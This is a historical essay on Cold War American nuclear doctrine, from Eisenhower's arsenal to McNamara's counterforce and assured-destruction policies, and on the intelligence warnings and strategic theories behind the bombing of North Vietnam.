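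Eisenhower's decision not to build the shelters is harder to judge. He was right that the country would not need them, but that doesn't show his reasoning was sound, because everyone who predicted peace for any reason was also right. If war had come, tens of millions of people might have died for lack of shelters that the government could have afforded.

Eisenhower's critics also complain, more broadly, that he resisted the experts' programmes and still ended up with an enormous arsenal. The United States had about 1,200 nuclear weapons in 1953 and more than 18,000 in 1960. History News Network's *The Real Eisenhower* says he watched the stockpile grow out of control, planned to strike first if he thought an attack was coming, and told his officials to keep their estimates of war damage low enough to make planning possible. That last instruction is disturbing because Eisenhower, who had a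 reputation for seeing through bad estimates, wanted realistic numbers about Soviet missiles but not about what a war would do to his own country.

Nuclear weapons were cheaper than soldiers, so Eisenhower, who wanted to save money and still deter the Soviets, had a reason to buy a lot of them. In late 1960 his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, examined the new joint plan for nuclear war and found that it assigned far more weapons to many targets than were needed to destroy them. Eisenhower was alarmed but did not stop the plan, which took effect under Kennedy.

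Historians disagree about what Eisenhower was thinking. The journalist Evan Thomas argues in *Ike's Bluff* that Eisenhower never meant to use nuclear weapons and hid this from everyone, including his staff. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books replies that the same documents could also show that he was confused, or that he meant his tough statements and used the peaceful ones as cover. If he was bluffing, it worked only because nobody called the bluff, and he left the weapons to successors who might have been willing to use them.

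### The farewell address

In a televised speech on 17 January 1961, three days before he left office, Eisenhower warned about the "military-industrial complex", and the warning became famous at once. A few paragraphs later he warned about a scientific and technological elite. This upset some of the scientists who had worked for him, although he had said in the same passage that the country should respect research. He explained to Kistiakowsky that he had meant military science, and near the end of his life he told Killian that his scientists were among the few people in Washington who had come to help the country and not themselves.

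York, who had run the Pentagon's research under Eisenhower, later asked him whether he had meant anyone in particular. Eisenhower named Edward Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun.

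## Civilian strategists in McNamara's Pentagon, 1961 to 1967

Robert McNamara became Kennedy's defence secretary four days after Eisenhower warned Americans about a scientific elite, and he began hiring RAND analysts to work in the Pentagon. He had been president of the Ford Motor Company for only weeks and knew little about nuclear weapons. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that he "clearly was not an expert on defense" and took the post only on condition that he could choose his own people.

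### Analysts in office

Charles Hitch, an economist from RAND, took charge of the Pentagon's budget. Alain Enthoven, who was about thirty, worked under him and applied systems analysis to nuclear forces. Henry Rowen, who had worked on the bomber-base study, handled policy towards NATO. The political scientist William Kaufmann joined as a consultant. According to *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), Kaufmann went on to serve seven defence secretaries and called himself a "ghost-writer" because he drafted so many of their speeches and memoranda.

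Enthoven could write policy himself, whereas Wohlstetter's team had needed about ninety briefings to persuade the Air Force to use its bases differently. *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008) describes the document in which he did so, the "draft presidential memorandum." Glenn Kent, who was an Air Force officer on the Pentagon's research staff, remembered it as neither a draft nor a memorandum, and said that it did not go to the president. It set out the country's military aims and the forces to buy for them. Enthoven wrote the nuclear part, in about thirty pages, and Hitch, McNamara and the research director, Harold Brown, went through it line by line. The Joint Chiefs could comment but had no veto. Strictly speaking, men like Enthoven were no longer strategists, because they now shared the power to decide.

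The generals resented this. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor William Kaufmann* (1996), Kaufmann admitted that the younger civilians, and McNamara too, were often rude to senior officers. When he was asked to revise the government's basic security policy, he also provoked the generals himself by changing "nuclear" to "non-nuclear" in a sentence that placed "main, but not sole, reliance" on nuclear weapons. He later thought the change had been silly and unnecessary.

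### Kaufmann's case for sparing cities

Kaufmann briefed McNamara on counterforce in February 1961. McNamara had inherited a war plan called the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. By Kaufmann's account it had two options, striking first and striking second, and in both Strategic Air Command would drop everything it could on the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. Kaufmann doubted that any president could order such an attack to defend Western Europe, and thought the allies had begun to doubt it too. He had argued similarly in 1954 that a threat deters only if the enemy believes it would be carried out.

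Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces and not at its cities. Kaufmann's version had four steps:

1. The United States attacks Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and other military targets, and avoids cities.
2. It keeps a well-protected reserve that could still destroy the cities.
3. Soviet leaders therefore have a reason to spare American cities, because they still have their own to lose.
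4. The two governments get a chance to stop the war.

The usual estimate was that a Soviet attack on American cities would kill about 100 million people. If the Soviets avoided the cities and Americans had some civil defence, the number might fall to 10 million. Kaufmann said in 1996 that the difference was large but that 10 million was still a terrible number. He did not think the lower number had made the American threat much more believable, except as public relations.

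McNamara had already heard the opposite case on 26 January, in his first week, when a Pentagon research group briefed him on a study called WSEG-50. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the study concluded that even if the United States struck first, counterforce alone was not "a high confidence measure" for preventing unacceptable damage. It also concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union should each be able to keep a retaliatory force that the other could not destroy. The group recommended a secure retaliatory force, with other forces to meet local attacks locally. McNamara nevertheless adopted Kaufmann's idea, but by 1965 he had accepted most of what the group had told him.

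### Schelling on Berlin and the hotline

In June 1961 Khrushchev renewed his threat to end Western rights in West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. The American garrison there could not have held the city, and the only nuclear plan was the SIOP. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, argued in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) that the plan rested on ideas that might not suit the crisis. He sketched a much smaller surprise attack on Soviet nuclear bases. His proposal exposed a problem with counterforce, which works best for the side that strikes first, before the enemy's bombers and missiles have left. On 13 September the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, briefed Kennedy on the SIOP. Wyrick's *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine* (2016) says that Kennedy rejected it as too inflexible to use.

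Thomas Schelling had written a short paper for the government that July, "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis". NATO planners tended to think of small nuclear weapons as a way to win a battle their troops were losing, but Schelling thought the effect on the battlefield would hardly matter. He expected that once anybody used a nuclear weapon, both governments would think mainly about how likely a general war had become. He therefore wanted the United States to plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". It should use very few weapons, choose targets for the impression they would make on Soviet leaders, and keep every weapon under tight central control.

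Kennedy read the paper over a weekend in late July and was impressed. In October he approved a sequence of military steps for Berlin. If conventional fighting failed, the sequence allowed a few nuclear attacks, mainly to show that the United States was willing to make them. This was close to what Schelling had advised, but the United States never had to try it. Khrushchev had closed the Berlin border with a wall in August, and in October he dropped his deadline for a settlement.

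Following the advice would have been dangerous, because it assumed that Soviet leaders would correctly interpret a nuclear explosion as a message within hours and while under attack. When Schelling ran crisis games for officials that autumn, the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when he pressed them. Critics later thought the bombing of North Vietnam reflected the same faith in force as a form of bargaining. In 1961, though, the advice was at least an improvement on the SIOP, which would have killed people across two continents in response to a fight over one city.

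Schelling also succeeded with a simpler proposal, a direct link between Washington and Moscow. An official group on accidental war, which he chaired, recommended it. Others had the same idea, including the State Department official Gerard Smith and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin, who campaigned for it in print. The government took it up in earnest after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive and Khrushchev broadcast his final answer on the radio to save time.

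The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened that August. It was a teleprinter rather than a telephone, so that each leader would have an exact text to translate and think about. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why American aircraft were moving in the Mediterranean. Unlike most of the strategists' other proposals, the hotline cost little, took nothing away from any military service and was useful to both sides even if they distrusted each other.

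### From Ann Arbor to assured destruction

McNamara presented counterforce to NATO ministers in secret at Athens in May 1962 and made it public in a speech at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor on 16 June. In *The No-Cities Doctrine* (McNamara, 1962), he said that the main aim in a nuclear war should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population". The United States would keep enough forces in reserve to destroy Soviet society "if driven to it", which would give the Soviets a strong incentive to spare American cities.

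The policy caused trouble with allies almost at once. It required a single government to control every Western weapon, because one French bomb on Moscow would end any agreement to spare cities. McNamara therefore told his audience that small national nuclear forces were "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility". Britain had such a force and France was building one. Shapley's *Promise and Power* (1993) describes the outrage in London and Paris, where officials thought Washington was trying to take away their independent weapons. In her view, McNamara had been backing away from the policy almost since he announced it.

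The Air Force liked the doctrine because it supported a larger missile force, and this alarmed McNamara. If American missiles had to destroy Soviet missiles, every new Soviet missile justified at least one more American one, with no obvious limit. The Air Force asked for as many as 3,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara eventually settled on 1,000.

The military case for targeting Soviet missiles was also getting weaker. The Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos and submarines, where they were harder to destroy. Enthoven pointed out that the United States did not intend to strike first, so most of its warheads would land on empty silos. McNamara even came to see some good in the Soviet improvements, a view that was hard to reconcile with continuing to buy weapons to threaten those missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966)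 quotes him as saying that with safer missiles there was "less pressure on them to carry out a preemptive strike" in a crisis.

According to *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara changed his mind in December 1963 and announced the change in February 1965. His new standard was assured destruction, the ability to destroy a set share of an attacker's society even after a surprise attack. In 1965 he put the share at a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry. He later lowered it to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of the industry.

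Nobody knew what share of the Soviet population and industry the United States had to threaten to deter the Soviet leaders. McNamara based his figures on the point at which extra warheads stopped adding much destruction. By the calculation he gave Congress in 1968, 200 one-megaton warheads would kill 21 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 72 per cent of Soviet industry. With 400 warheads, the figures would be 30 and 76 per cent. Another 400, for a total of 800, would kill a further 9 per cent of the population but destroy only a further 1 per cent of industry, because they would fall on small towns.

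So the standard was mainly a way of telling the Air Force when to stop, and it seems to have worked. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that between the 1962 and 1967 budgets, total defence spending rose from $44.9 billion to $61.4 billion while spending on strategic offensive forces fell from $7.6 billion to $5.1 billion. They suspected the Vietnam War was part of the reason. They also had trouble working out what the policy was. In April 1966 their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, asked for a paper assembling McNamara's "fragmented" statements into a philosophy.

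### Kent's damage-limiting study

Assured destruction measured the damage the United States could do to the Soviet Union. McNamara also wanted to know how many Americans he could save. Kent spent most of 1964 on that question, and his study is a good example of analysis that a busy leader could check for himself.

It grew out of a mistake he had noticed in an Army briefing. The Army wanted to build Nike-X, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors to protect cities from missiles. In its study, the Army assumed that the Soviets would send exactly two missiles at each target. Each missile would release one warhead and nine decoys, which the radar could not tell apart. A site had 40 interceptors, so it could fire two at each of the 20 objects. If each interceptor worked half the time, two would stop a warhead 75 per cent of the time, and the site would stop both warheads 56 per cent of the time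 (0.75 × 0.75).

Kent had just spent a year at Harvard, where Schelling had taught him to ask which side has the last move. The Army had wrongly given it to the Americans. The Soviets would be able to watch the Americans build each site. They could then send three missiles instead of two, and the third would meet no interceptors, or they could attack a city with no defences. Brown agreed as soon as he heard the argument and told the Army to start again.

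In the full study, the Soviets could adjust their attack to whatever the Americans built. Kent's team ranked circles of American territory by population and industry, each about as wide as the area a one-megaton bomb would destroy. The two most valuable circles were in Manhattan. The team then compared five ways to protect them: civil defence, missile defence, bomber defence, attacks on Soviet missiles and bases, and hunting Soviet submarines. It moved money among these until an extra dollar spent on each would save the same number of people. Against a Soviet force costing $37 billion, keeping 70 per cent of Americans alive would cost $28 billion. Of this, $12.8 billion would go on missile defence, about $6 billion on offensive forces, $5.2 billion on civil defence, about $3 billion on bomber defence and about $1 billion on hunting submarines.

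But the Soviets could respond by buying more missiles, so the study calculated how much the United States would have to spend to offset each extra dollar of Soviet spending.

| Share of Americans surviving | Published ratio of American to Soviet cost | Corrected ratio | American cost of cancelling an extra $10 billion of Soviet missiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.8 | about 2 | about $20 billion |
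| 90% | 1.7 | probably 6 | about $60 billion |

The published ratios used the official exchange rate between the rouble and the dollar, which made Soviet missiles look too expensive. Kent's team noticed this late and recalculated, assuming that a missile cost both countries about the same. At the 70 per cent level, the correction reversed the conclusion. With a ratio of 0.8, the United States could win the race while spending less than the Soviet Union, whereas with a ratio of 2 it would have to spend twice as much and would run out of money first. Kent says that the charts McNamara saw used the corrected figures.

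McNamara could understand the result without following the computations. He only had to accept that the Soviets would react and that a Soviet missile cost roughly what an American one did. He concluded that the United States would probably lose this race and should avoid it. He also saw that critics would seize on the fact that 70 per cent survival meant about 60 million dead. He proposed negotiating a treaty to limit missile defences instead. He and Johnson put the idea to Kosygin in June 1967 without success, and that September McNamara announced a small missile defence aimed mainly at China. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972.

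Kent believed that his study had changed American policy, and pointed out that "limiting damage" disappeared from the list of aims in the 1964 memorandum. But if McNamara changed his mind in December 1963, he did so before Kent began the study. McNamara also kept discussing damage limitation in public, and the Joint Chiefs found it in his testimony as late as 1966. The study more likely gave him a strong argument for a decision he was already making. The advice was still sound, even if he used it to justify that decision.

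The Air Force fought over the details. Enthoven had planned to aim no Minuteman warheads at Soviet silos. Kent recommended aiming one at each, because this was worthwhile even if only a fifth of the silos still held missiles. An Air Force general wanted two per silo, and insisted that each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. Kent replied that the general's high estimate weakened the case for a second warhead, which would then raise the chance of destroying the silo by only 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percentage points. On Kent's own estimate of 60 per cent, it would add 24 points. The general complained to LeMay, by then the Air Force chief of staff, who threatened to demote Kent to colonel until he heard the arithmetic, then walked out.

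### Kahn and civil defence

Herman Kahn, a physicist who left RAND in 1961, had campaigned for years for the kind of protection that Kent's study priced. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he argued that a nuclear war could be terrible and still leave the country able to recover, and that 20 million dead was a very different outcome from 40 million. He wanted fallout shelters, radiation meters and plans for rebuilding the economy. Kaufmann's doctrine needed similar protection, because if both sides spared cities, fallout from attacks on military bases would become one of the main causes of death.

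For a while the government seemed to agree. During the Berlin crisis Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million to mark and stock shelters in existing buildings, and got it. He then asked for $695 million for 1963, much of it to help schools and hospitals build new shelters, but Congress gave him $113 million. The House passed a shelter bill in 1963, but a Senate subcommittee shelved it in March 1964.

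Kahn's jokes about the end of civilisation in his lectures did not help his case, and a reviewer in *Scientific American* called his book "a moral tract on mass murder". The Berlin crisis had also frightened people into asking whether they would have to shoot neighbours who tried to get into their shelters, and once the crisis passed, most preferred not to think about the subject. Some critics feared that a country with shelters would be more willing to fight.

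The cost per life saved was never the main problem. Kent's team gave civil defence almost a fifth of the money in its plan but left out blast shelters in the largest cities, although at high levels of spending these saved at least as many lives per dollar as missile defence. Kent explains that such shelters would protect people but not factories. Contractors for the civil defence agency reasonably objected, since whether factories should count was a question for McNamara or Congress, not the analysts. The dispute made no difference because the government carried out none of these plans.

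### The doctrine and the war plan

McNamara's public doctrine changed twice in three years, but the war plan changed only once. A new SIOP, adopted in 1962, separated military targets from cities and gave the president several options, including withholding the attack on cities. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the plan aimed only 18 per cent of American nuclear weapons at cities and industry. When McNamara turned to assured destruction, the planners did not retarget the other weapons at cities, and the plan kept roughly the same structure until the mid-1970s.

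The government dropped Kaufmann's advice from its public statements and its buying decisions, but kept much of it in the instructions for fighting a war. Wyrick argues that a country's war plans become a bluff when there is a wide gap between what it says it will do and what its forces can do. That is too harsh for this case, because the United States could have destroyed Soviet cities. The gap mattered more at home, where voters and members of Congress heard about a policy of deterrence but knew very little about the targets.

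Part of the reason was that civilians in Washington wrote the doctrine while a military staff at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha wrote the plan. Kent had helped to set this up as a colonel in 1960. The Army and Navy were disputing how much damage the first SIOP would do and whether it was too much. He advised the Air Force to treat those questions as irrelevant and to describe the plan simply as the best way to assign the weapons the country already had. Eisenhower's defence secretary approved the plan on that basis, so nobody had to decide how much destruction was enough.

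Later in the 1960s, three of McNamara's analysts examined the plan and asked for a full review. The Air Force feared they meant to take the plan away from Omaha, and told Kent to show they were wrong. He picked one item that the analysts had called "ridiculous", the assignment of 200 warheads to 40 sites near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, where intelligence analysts thought the Soviets were building missile defences. Kent assumed that each site had 15 interceptors and that each interceptor worked 80 per cent of the time. On those assumptions, if the United States launched 1,000 warheads, 520 would get through if it ignored the sites, but 694 would reach their other targets if it fired 200 of the 1,000 at the sites first.

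The analysts said they would not get into a numbers game, and they lost the argument. Their report went no further, and the staff in Omaha kept control of the nuclear war plan. Kent's calculations were correct, but the Tallinn sites turned out to be anti-aircraft defences.

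## Vietnam: warnings refused and theories applied, 1964 to 1968

McNamara revised the plans for nuclear war while he was running a conventional war in Vietnam. Communist North Vietnam, which Ho Chi Minh governed from Hanoi, supported the Viet Cong insurgency in the South, and the United States backed the southern government in Saigon. From March 1965 to November 1968, American aircraft bombed the North in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. Its aims were to cut the flow of men and supplies to the South, punish the North for its part in the war, break its will, bring it to negotiate, and raise morale in Saigon and the United States. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff study *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972) finds that the bombing punished the North but achieved none of the other aims.

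Much of the evidence comes from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages that McNamara ordered in 1967. Ellsberg, who had worked on it, leaked it to the press in 1971. The Papers are unusually good evidence of what officials argued, because they quote memoranda those officials wrote before they knew how the war would end. They are weaker evidence of what President Johnson thought, because they draw mainly on Pentagon files. The Senate's researchers also found gaps in their record of what the intelligence agencies had told him.

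### Graduated pressure

In February 1964 Walt Rostow, who ran policy planning at the State Department, proposed threatening to bomb North Vietnam's factories. He thought Ho Chi Minh would call off the Viet Cong because he had "an industrial complex to protect" and was no longer a guerrilla with nothing to lose. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who served on several of the planning groups, traces the idea through the government in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. In March Johnson told the military to prepare for "graduated overt military pressure" on the North. That November a group under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, offered Johnson three kinds of bombing: reprisals for particular attacks, a "fast squeeze" of sudden heavy raids, and a "slow squeeze" that would grow by steps. Johnson's government chose the slow squeeze, although the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit hard.

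The reasoning went like this:

1. The United States bombs minor targets and spares the valuable ones around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong.
2. It moves the bombing gradually north, so that Hanoi expects worse.
3. Hanoi's leaders compare what they stand to lose with what they gain from the war in the South.
4. They give in while they still have something to save.

North Vietnam's factories were hostages, spared so that the United States could still threaten to destroy them, much as Soviet cities were in Kaufmann's doctrine. Escalating in small steps also seemed less likely to bring China into the war. According to the Pentagon Papers, some officials hoped that "carefully calculated doses of force could bring about predictable and desirable responses".

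The third step was the weak point. Clodfelter (2015), a historian of the air war, describes the planners' assumption that Ho, as a rational man, must prize his industry, but a rational man could prize something else more. Modern industry produced roughly $190 million a year, about 12 per cent of the national product of $1.6 billion, and the Joint Chiefs at first found only eight industrial plants worth listing as targets. The United States was threatening to destroy these plants unless Hanoi gave up uniting the country, a cause for which Ho's movement had already fought the French for eight years.

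The theory also required Hanoi to understand the bombing as an offer. In May 1965 the United States stopped bombing for five days, got no answer and resumed. Cooper's *When Narratives Clash* recounts that Secretary of State Dean Rusk compared the pause to a telephone call that Hanoi had failed to pick up. Townsend Hoopes, then at the Pentagon, remarked that Rusk did not explain why the Americans hadn't let the phone ring a little longer.

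### Schelling's part in it

Schelling, who had advised on Berlin in 1961, was the leading theorist of this kind of bargaining. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he wrote that the "power to hurt" is useful mainly while a government holds it in reserve, because the enemy can still act to avoid the pain. He also distinguished deterrence from "compellence", his term for making an enemy do something, which he thought was usually harder. An enemy can comply with a deterrent threat by doing nothing, without admitting that he noticed it. A compellent threat requires him to act publicly, and he needs to know how far to go and whether the punishment will then stop.

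Fred Kaplan, a journalist who has written a history of the nuclear strategists, argued in *Slate* in 2005 that Johnson and McNamara adopted Schelling's concept in early 1964. It reached them through John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor and friend of Schelling's who became McNamara's closest adviser on Vietnam. By Kaplan's account, McNaughton asked Schelling that spring what sort of bombing would make Hanoi give way. They needed to name something that the North would stop doing under bombing, that the Americans could see had stopped, and that the North could not simply resume when the bombing ended. They talked for more than an hour and could not think of anything. Schelling did conclude that the bombing would work within a few weeks or not at all.

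If the story is accurate, Schelling's most useful advice was that his theory did not fit the case, and the government applied the theory anyway. The story presumably depends on Schelling's memory, because McNaughton died in a plane crash in 1967.

The evidence that Schelling caused the policy is thin. A former RAND consultant, reviewing a history of the corporation for ZNetwork, called the escalating bombing a "RAND-conceived" strategy but cited no document to support this. The political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) argued that such critics misread Schelling and exaggerated his contribution to the war. The dates are more consistent with the blog's view. Rostow's proposal came in February 1964 and rested on an argument about economic development, Johnson's planning order followed in March, and *Arms and Influence* appeared a year after the bombing began. Schelling had published *The Strategy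 of Conflict* in 1960, so his ideas were certainly in circulation, and McNaughton knew them well. But Johnson feared both China and being accused of weakness, which gave him his own reasons to escalate slowly. Schelling's work probably helped officials describe the slow squeeze more than it persuaded them to choose it.

### The SIGMA war games

The Joint Chiefs tested the policy in a war game a year before the bombing began. According to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*, three teams of about fifteen people played from 6 to 9 April 1964. They were mostly military officers, from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general, but included diplomats and intelligence officers. In the scenario, the Saigon government was failing and the United States bombed the North to save it. The North took heavy damage but increased its attacks in the South. By the end the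 American team could either expand the war, at the risk of bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. Ford attended the last day, when LeMay, one of the senior officers reviewing the result, furiously accused the organisers of rigging the game.

Senior officials played a second game in September, and it went no better. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reports that General Wheeler led the North Vietnamese side and answered the bombing by sending more troops south. The game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam worse off than ever.

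Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, examined the whole series, from 1962 to 1967, and found much the same outcome under different scenarios, rules and players. In the first game, the communist team said it meant to win "even though it might take years", while the Americans seemed to be trying not to lose. LeMay and McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser and William's brother, dismissed the games as biased. So did McNamara, who thought they gave too much weight to emotion and too little to rational calculation of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no sign that the results got past McNamara, but Robert Johnson, a State Department planner who took part in the work, thought the president had probably read them.

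A war game cannot predict a war, and because Americans played the North Vietnamese, these games showed only what American officers would do in Hanoi's place. That still damaged the case for the slow squeeze, which assumed that any rational leader would give in. Wheeler, who was unsentimental and had no sympathy for Hanoi, did not give in when he played its side.

### The intelligence estimates and Ball's memorandum

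Intelligence officers had already seen an unwelcome estimate sent back. In late 1962 CIA analysts drafted one that listed South Vietnam's "very great weaknesses", and John McCone, the agency's director, told them to consult the officials running the policy. The final version, of April 1963, said the situation was improving. Within four weeks, riots in Hue began the crisis that ended in the murder of South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. McCone later said he regretted his part in the estimate.

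Over the next two years officials received several more warnings, most of which Ford helped to write or saw at the time.

| Date | Who gave it | Main finding | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1964 | Robert Johnson's working group, which examined Rostow's plan | Hanoi wanted control of all Vietnam more than it wanted its factories, and would answer escalation with escalation | Officials restricted its circulation; someone passed it to George Ball months later |
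| June 1964 | The CIA's Board of National Estimates | If South Vietnam and Laos fell, no other country would quickly follow, except possibly Cambodia | It came over two months after the government had made the opposite view official policy |
| November 1964 | The intelligence panel of William Bundy's group | Most North Vietnamese were farmers whom bombing would hardly affect, and Hanoi would probably accept some damage | The government chose the slow squeeze |
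| April 1965 | A CIA officer, in a private memorandum to McCone | The United States would more likely than not have to leave without achieving its aims | Ford knew of no reply |

The June estimate contradicted the "domino" theory, the belief that a communist victory in Vietnam would topple one Asian government after another. In 1975 communists took South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, but took no other country in the region.

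The intelligence officers' record is less clear-cut than it looks in hindsight. In *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers*, Ford (1964) told McCone in November that he and three colleagues agreed with Bundy's group that the United States needed new courses of action to prevent the South's collapse. In March 1966 a CIA report recommended heavier bombing to increase the war's burden on Hanoi. Ford later emphasised, in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, that the analysts had continually doubted whether military pressure alone could win. They had, but an official could share that doubt and still favour combining military pressure with something else.

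George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, opposed the bombing outright. He had helped study what Allied bombing did to Germany in the Second World War, and he drew on Robert Johnson's report and the war games. On 5 October 1964 he sent Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy a 67-page memorandum that compared four courses: continuing as before, taking over the war, bombing the North, and seeking a political settlement. He argued that American forces could not make up for the lack of an effective government in Saigon. He also warned that once the United States started, it might not be able to stop, and compared it to someone riding a tiger who may not get to choose where to climb off.

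McNamara was shocked that Ball had put such thoughts on paper. Ball recalled that Rusk and Bundy treated the memorandum as a distraction from the question of how to win. The State Department's historians found no formal discussion of it until 7 November, when it was one of the papers before William Bundy's group. Ball also recalled that Johnson did not read it until late February 1965, after ordering the bombing.

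On 1 July 1965, in a memorandum that the diplomatic history archive ADST reproduces, Ball again warned Johnson that nobody could promise him victory however many troops he sent. Johnson sent more that month. In January 1966, during a 37-day pause in the bombing, Ball argued in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* that bombing "cannot win the war, only enlarge it", and that continuing it would more than likely lead to war with China. Johnson resumed the bombing six days later. Ball was right that bombing would not win the war, but wrong about war with China, the danger he put first. China sent some 40,000 people to keep the North's roads and railways open but never openly fought the Americans.

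### What the prisoners told RAND

RAND was asking the enemy what they thought, which Ball could only infer. In 1964 the Pentagon commissioned RAND to find out who the Viet Cong were and why they fought. The first team's report, which RAND published in early 1965, drew mainly on interviews with 145 prisoners, defectors and suspects. The team found disciplined men who believed they were fighting the Americans for their country's independence, as they or their fathers had fought the French. The team briefed the Joint Chiefs, the Air Staff, the State Department and others.

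Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union, then took over the work in Saigon and reached a more encouraging conclusion. *Some Impressions of Viet Cong Vulnerabilities* (Goure and Thomson, 1965) used interviews with prisoners and defectors to describe the weaknesses that heavier military action was creating, and suggested how propaganda could exploit them. Gouré told many visiting officials that air power was breaking the Viet Cong's morale. The BBC essay *Could one man have shortened the Vietnam War?* repeats a story that Johnson carried a summary of Gouré's findings in his pocket.

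RAND later brought in Konrad Kellen, a German-born analyst who had studied enemy morale in the Second World War. In a recorded interview that Gladwell plays in *Saigon, 1965*, Kellen said he quickly found Gouré "extremely partisan". Kellen read the same kind of interviews as Gouré and concluded that the Viet Cong would not give up. One that stayed with him was with a captured officer who said his side could not win and, several pages later, said the Americans could not win either. Someone who stopped reading after the first answer would have thought the officer demoralised, but he seemed to have stopped thinking in terms of winning and losing and meant to go on fighting.

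Kellen's reading was sounder. The interviewees often described hunger, illness and fear of aircraft, but miserable soldiers often keep fighting. The sample was also biased toward Gouré's view, since everyone in it had surrendered, defected or been captured. Almost all of it came from the South, so it offered little evidence of whether bombing the North was changing minds in Hanoi.

Gouré's version prevailed even though the first team had briefed many of the same offices. By 1965 those offices had a bombing campaign to run, the Air Force was RAND's main sponsor, and Gouré gave them findings they could use. He could hardly have caused the decision to bomb, since Johnson made it within weeks of Gouré's arrival in Saigon, but the government used his work to justify continuing.

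### The fuel raids and the JASON study

McNamara changed his mind after the United States tried the Joint Chiefs' proposal to bomb North Vietnam's fuel storage. The country had no oil wells or refineries, and 97 per cent of its fuel storage was at thirteen sites. The chiefs expected an attack on these sites to hurt the supply of the war more than an attack on any other set of targets, and Rostow supported them by citing the effect of such raids on Germany. The raids began on 29 June 1966 and within about a month had destroyed 70 per cent of the large storage tanks. But the North Vietnamese had spread fuel around the country in drums, and tankers now unloaded offshore onto barges. By September the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency could find no fuel shortage and agreed that the raids had failed.

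Meanwhile some of the country's leading scientists were studying the bombing as a whole through JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advised the Pentagon. In four reports delivered on 29 August, they found that the flow of men and supplies to the South had grown since the bombing began, and that its size depended on how much Hanoi wanted to send. They wrote that the planners had ignored a well-documented pattern in which attacks on a society strengthen its support for the government and teach it to repair damage quickly. The Pentagon Papers credit the reports with a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara.

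A second JASON study, in December 1967, found that the Soviet Union, China and their allies had given the North about $1.6 billion in aid since the bombing began, more than four times the value of what the bombs had destroyed. The North was a stronger military power than before the bombing.

Pentagon civilians and the CIA later estimated that Communist forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day from outside, and that bombing destroyed 20 to 35 per cent of the supplies moving through Laos. The supplies kept coming because, even at the higher rate of loss, the North could deliver 15 truckloads by sending about 23.

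Many officers and members of Congress blamed the restrictions on the bombing. The Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967) charged that gradualism had "shackled the true potential of airpower". This was a fair criticism of gradualism, which had given Hanoi time to disperse its stores and build air defences. In early 1966 almost 80 per cent of the North's modern industry was still off limits. The charge is less convincing as an answer to JASON, because the weapons came from Soviet and Chinese factories that no American planned to bomb. The Joint Chiefs believed that closing the ports as well would cut off the supplies the North needed to fight, while the CIA thought the land routes from China could carry enough to keep it fighting. Nobody could settle this in the 1960s, because Johnson would not risk hitting Soviet ships.

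The JASON scientists, who had told McNamara that bombing did not work, also proposed replacing it with a barrier of mines and electronic sensors across the northern edge of South Vietnam and into Laos. Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, ridiculed the idea, but within weeks McNamara had a general working on it. The Marines built part of a fortified line and never finished it. The sensors went to Laos, where the Air Force used them to find trucks to bomb, so the scientists' proposal contributed to more bombing.

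### Why the warnings failed

Leslie Gelb directed the Pentagon Papers project and later argued, in *The Irony of Vietnam* (Gelb and Betts, 1979), that officials knew the risks when they entered the war and kept choosing middle courses. The documents support much of this argument. In July 1965, as Johnson was deciding whether to send a large ground force, McNaughton drafted a memorandum that gave 200,000 to 400,000 American troops no better than an even chance of winning by 1968, according to the Pentagon Papers' *The Air War in North Vietnam*.

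A president who thinks that doing nothing will certainly fail, and sooner, may choose to bomb even when warned that bombing will probably fail. Robert Johnson admitted that his group had found no other strategy likely to prevent a communist victory. Ball proposed a negotiated settlement, but most of his colleagues expected that to end in a communist government too, so the critics were asking the president to choose a defeat. JASON's reports had more effect on McNamara partly because they offered him an alternative, the barrier. The Pentagon Papers suggest that without it, disillusionment with the bombing might not have moved him.

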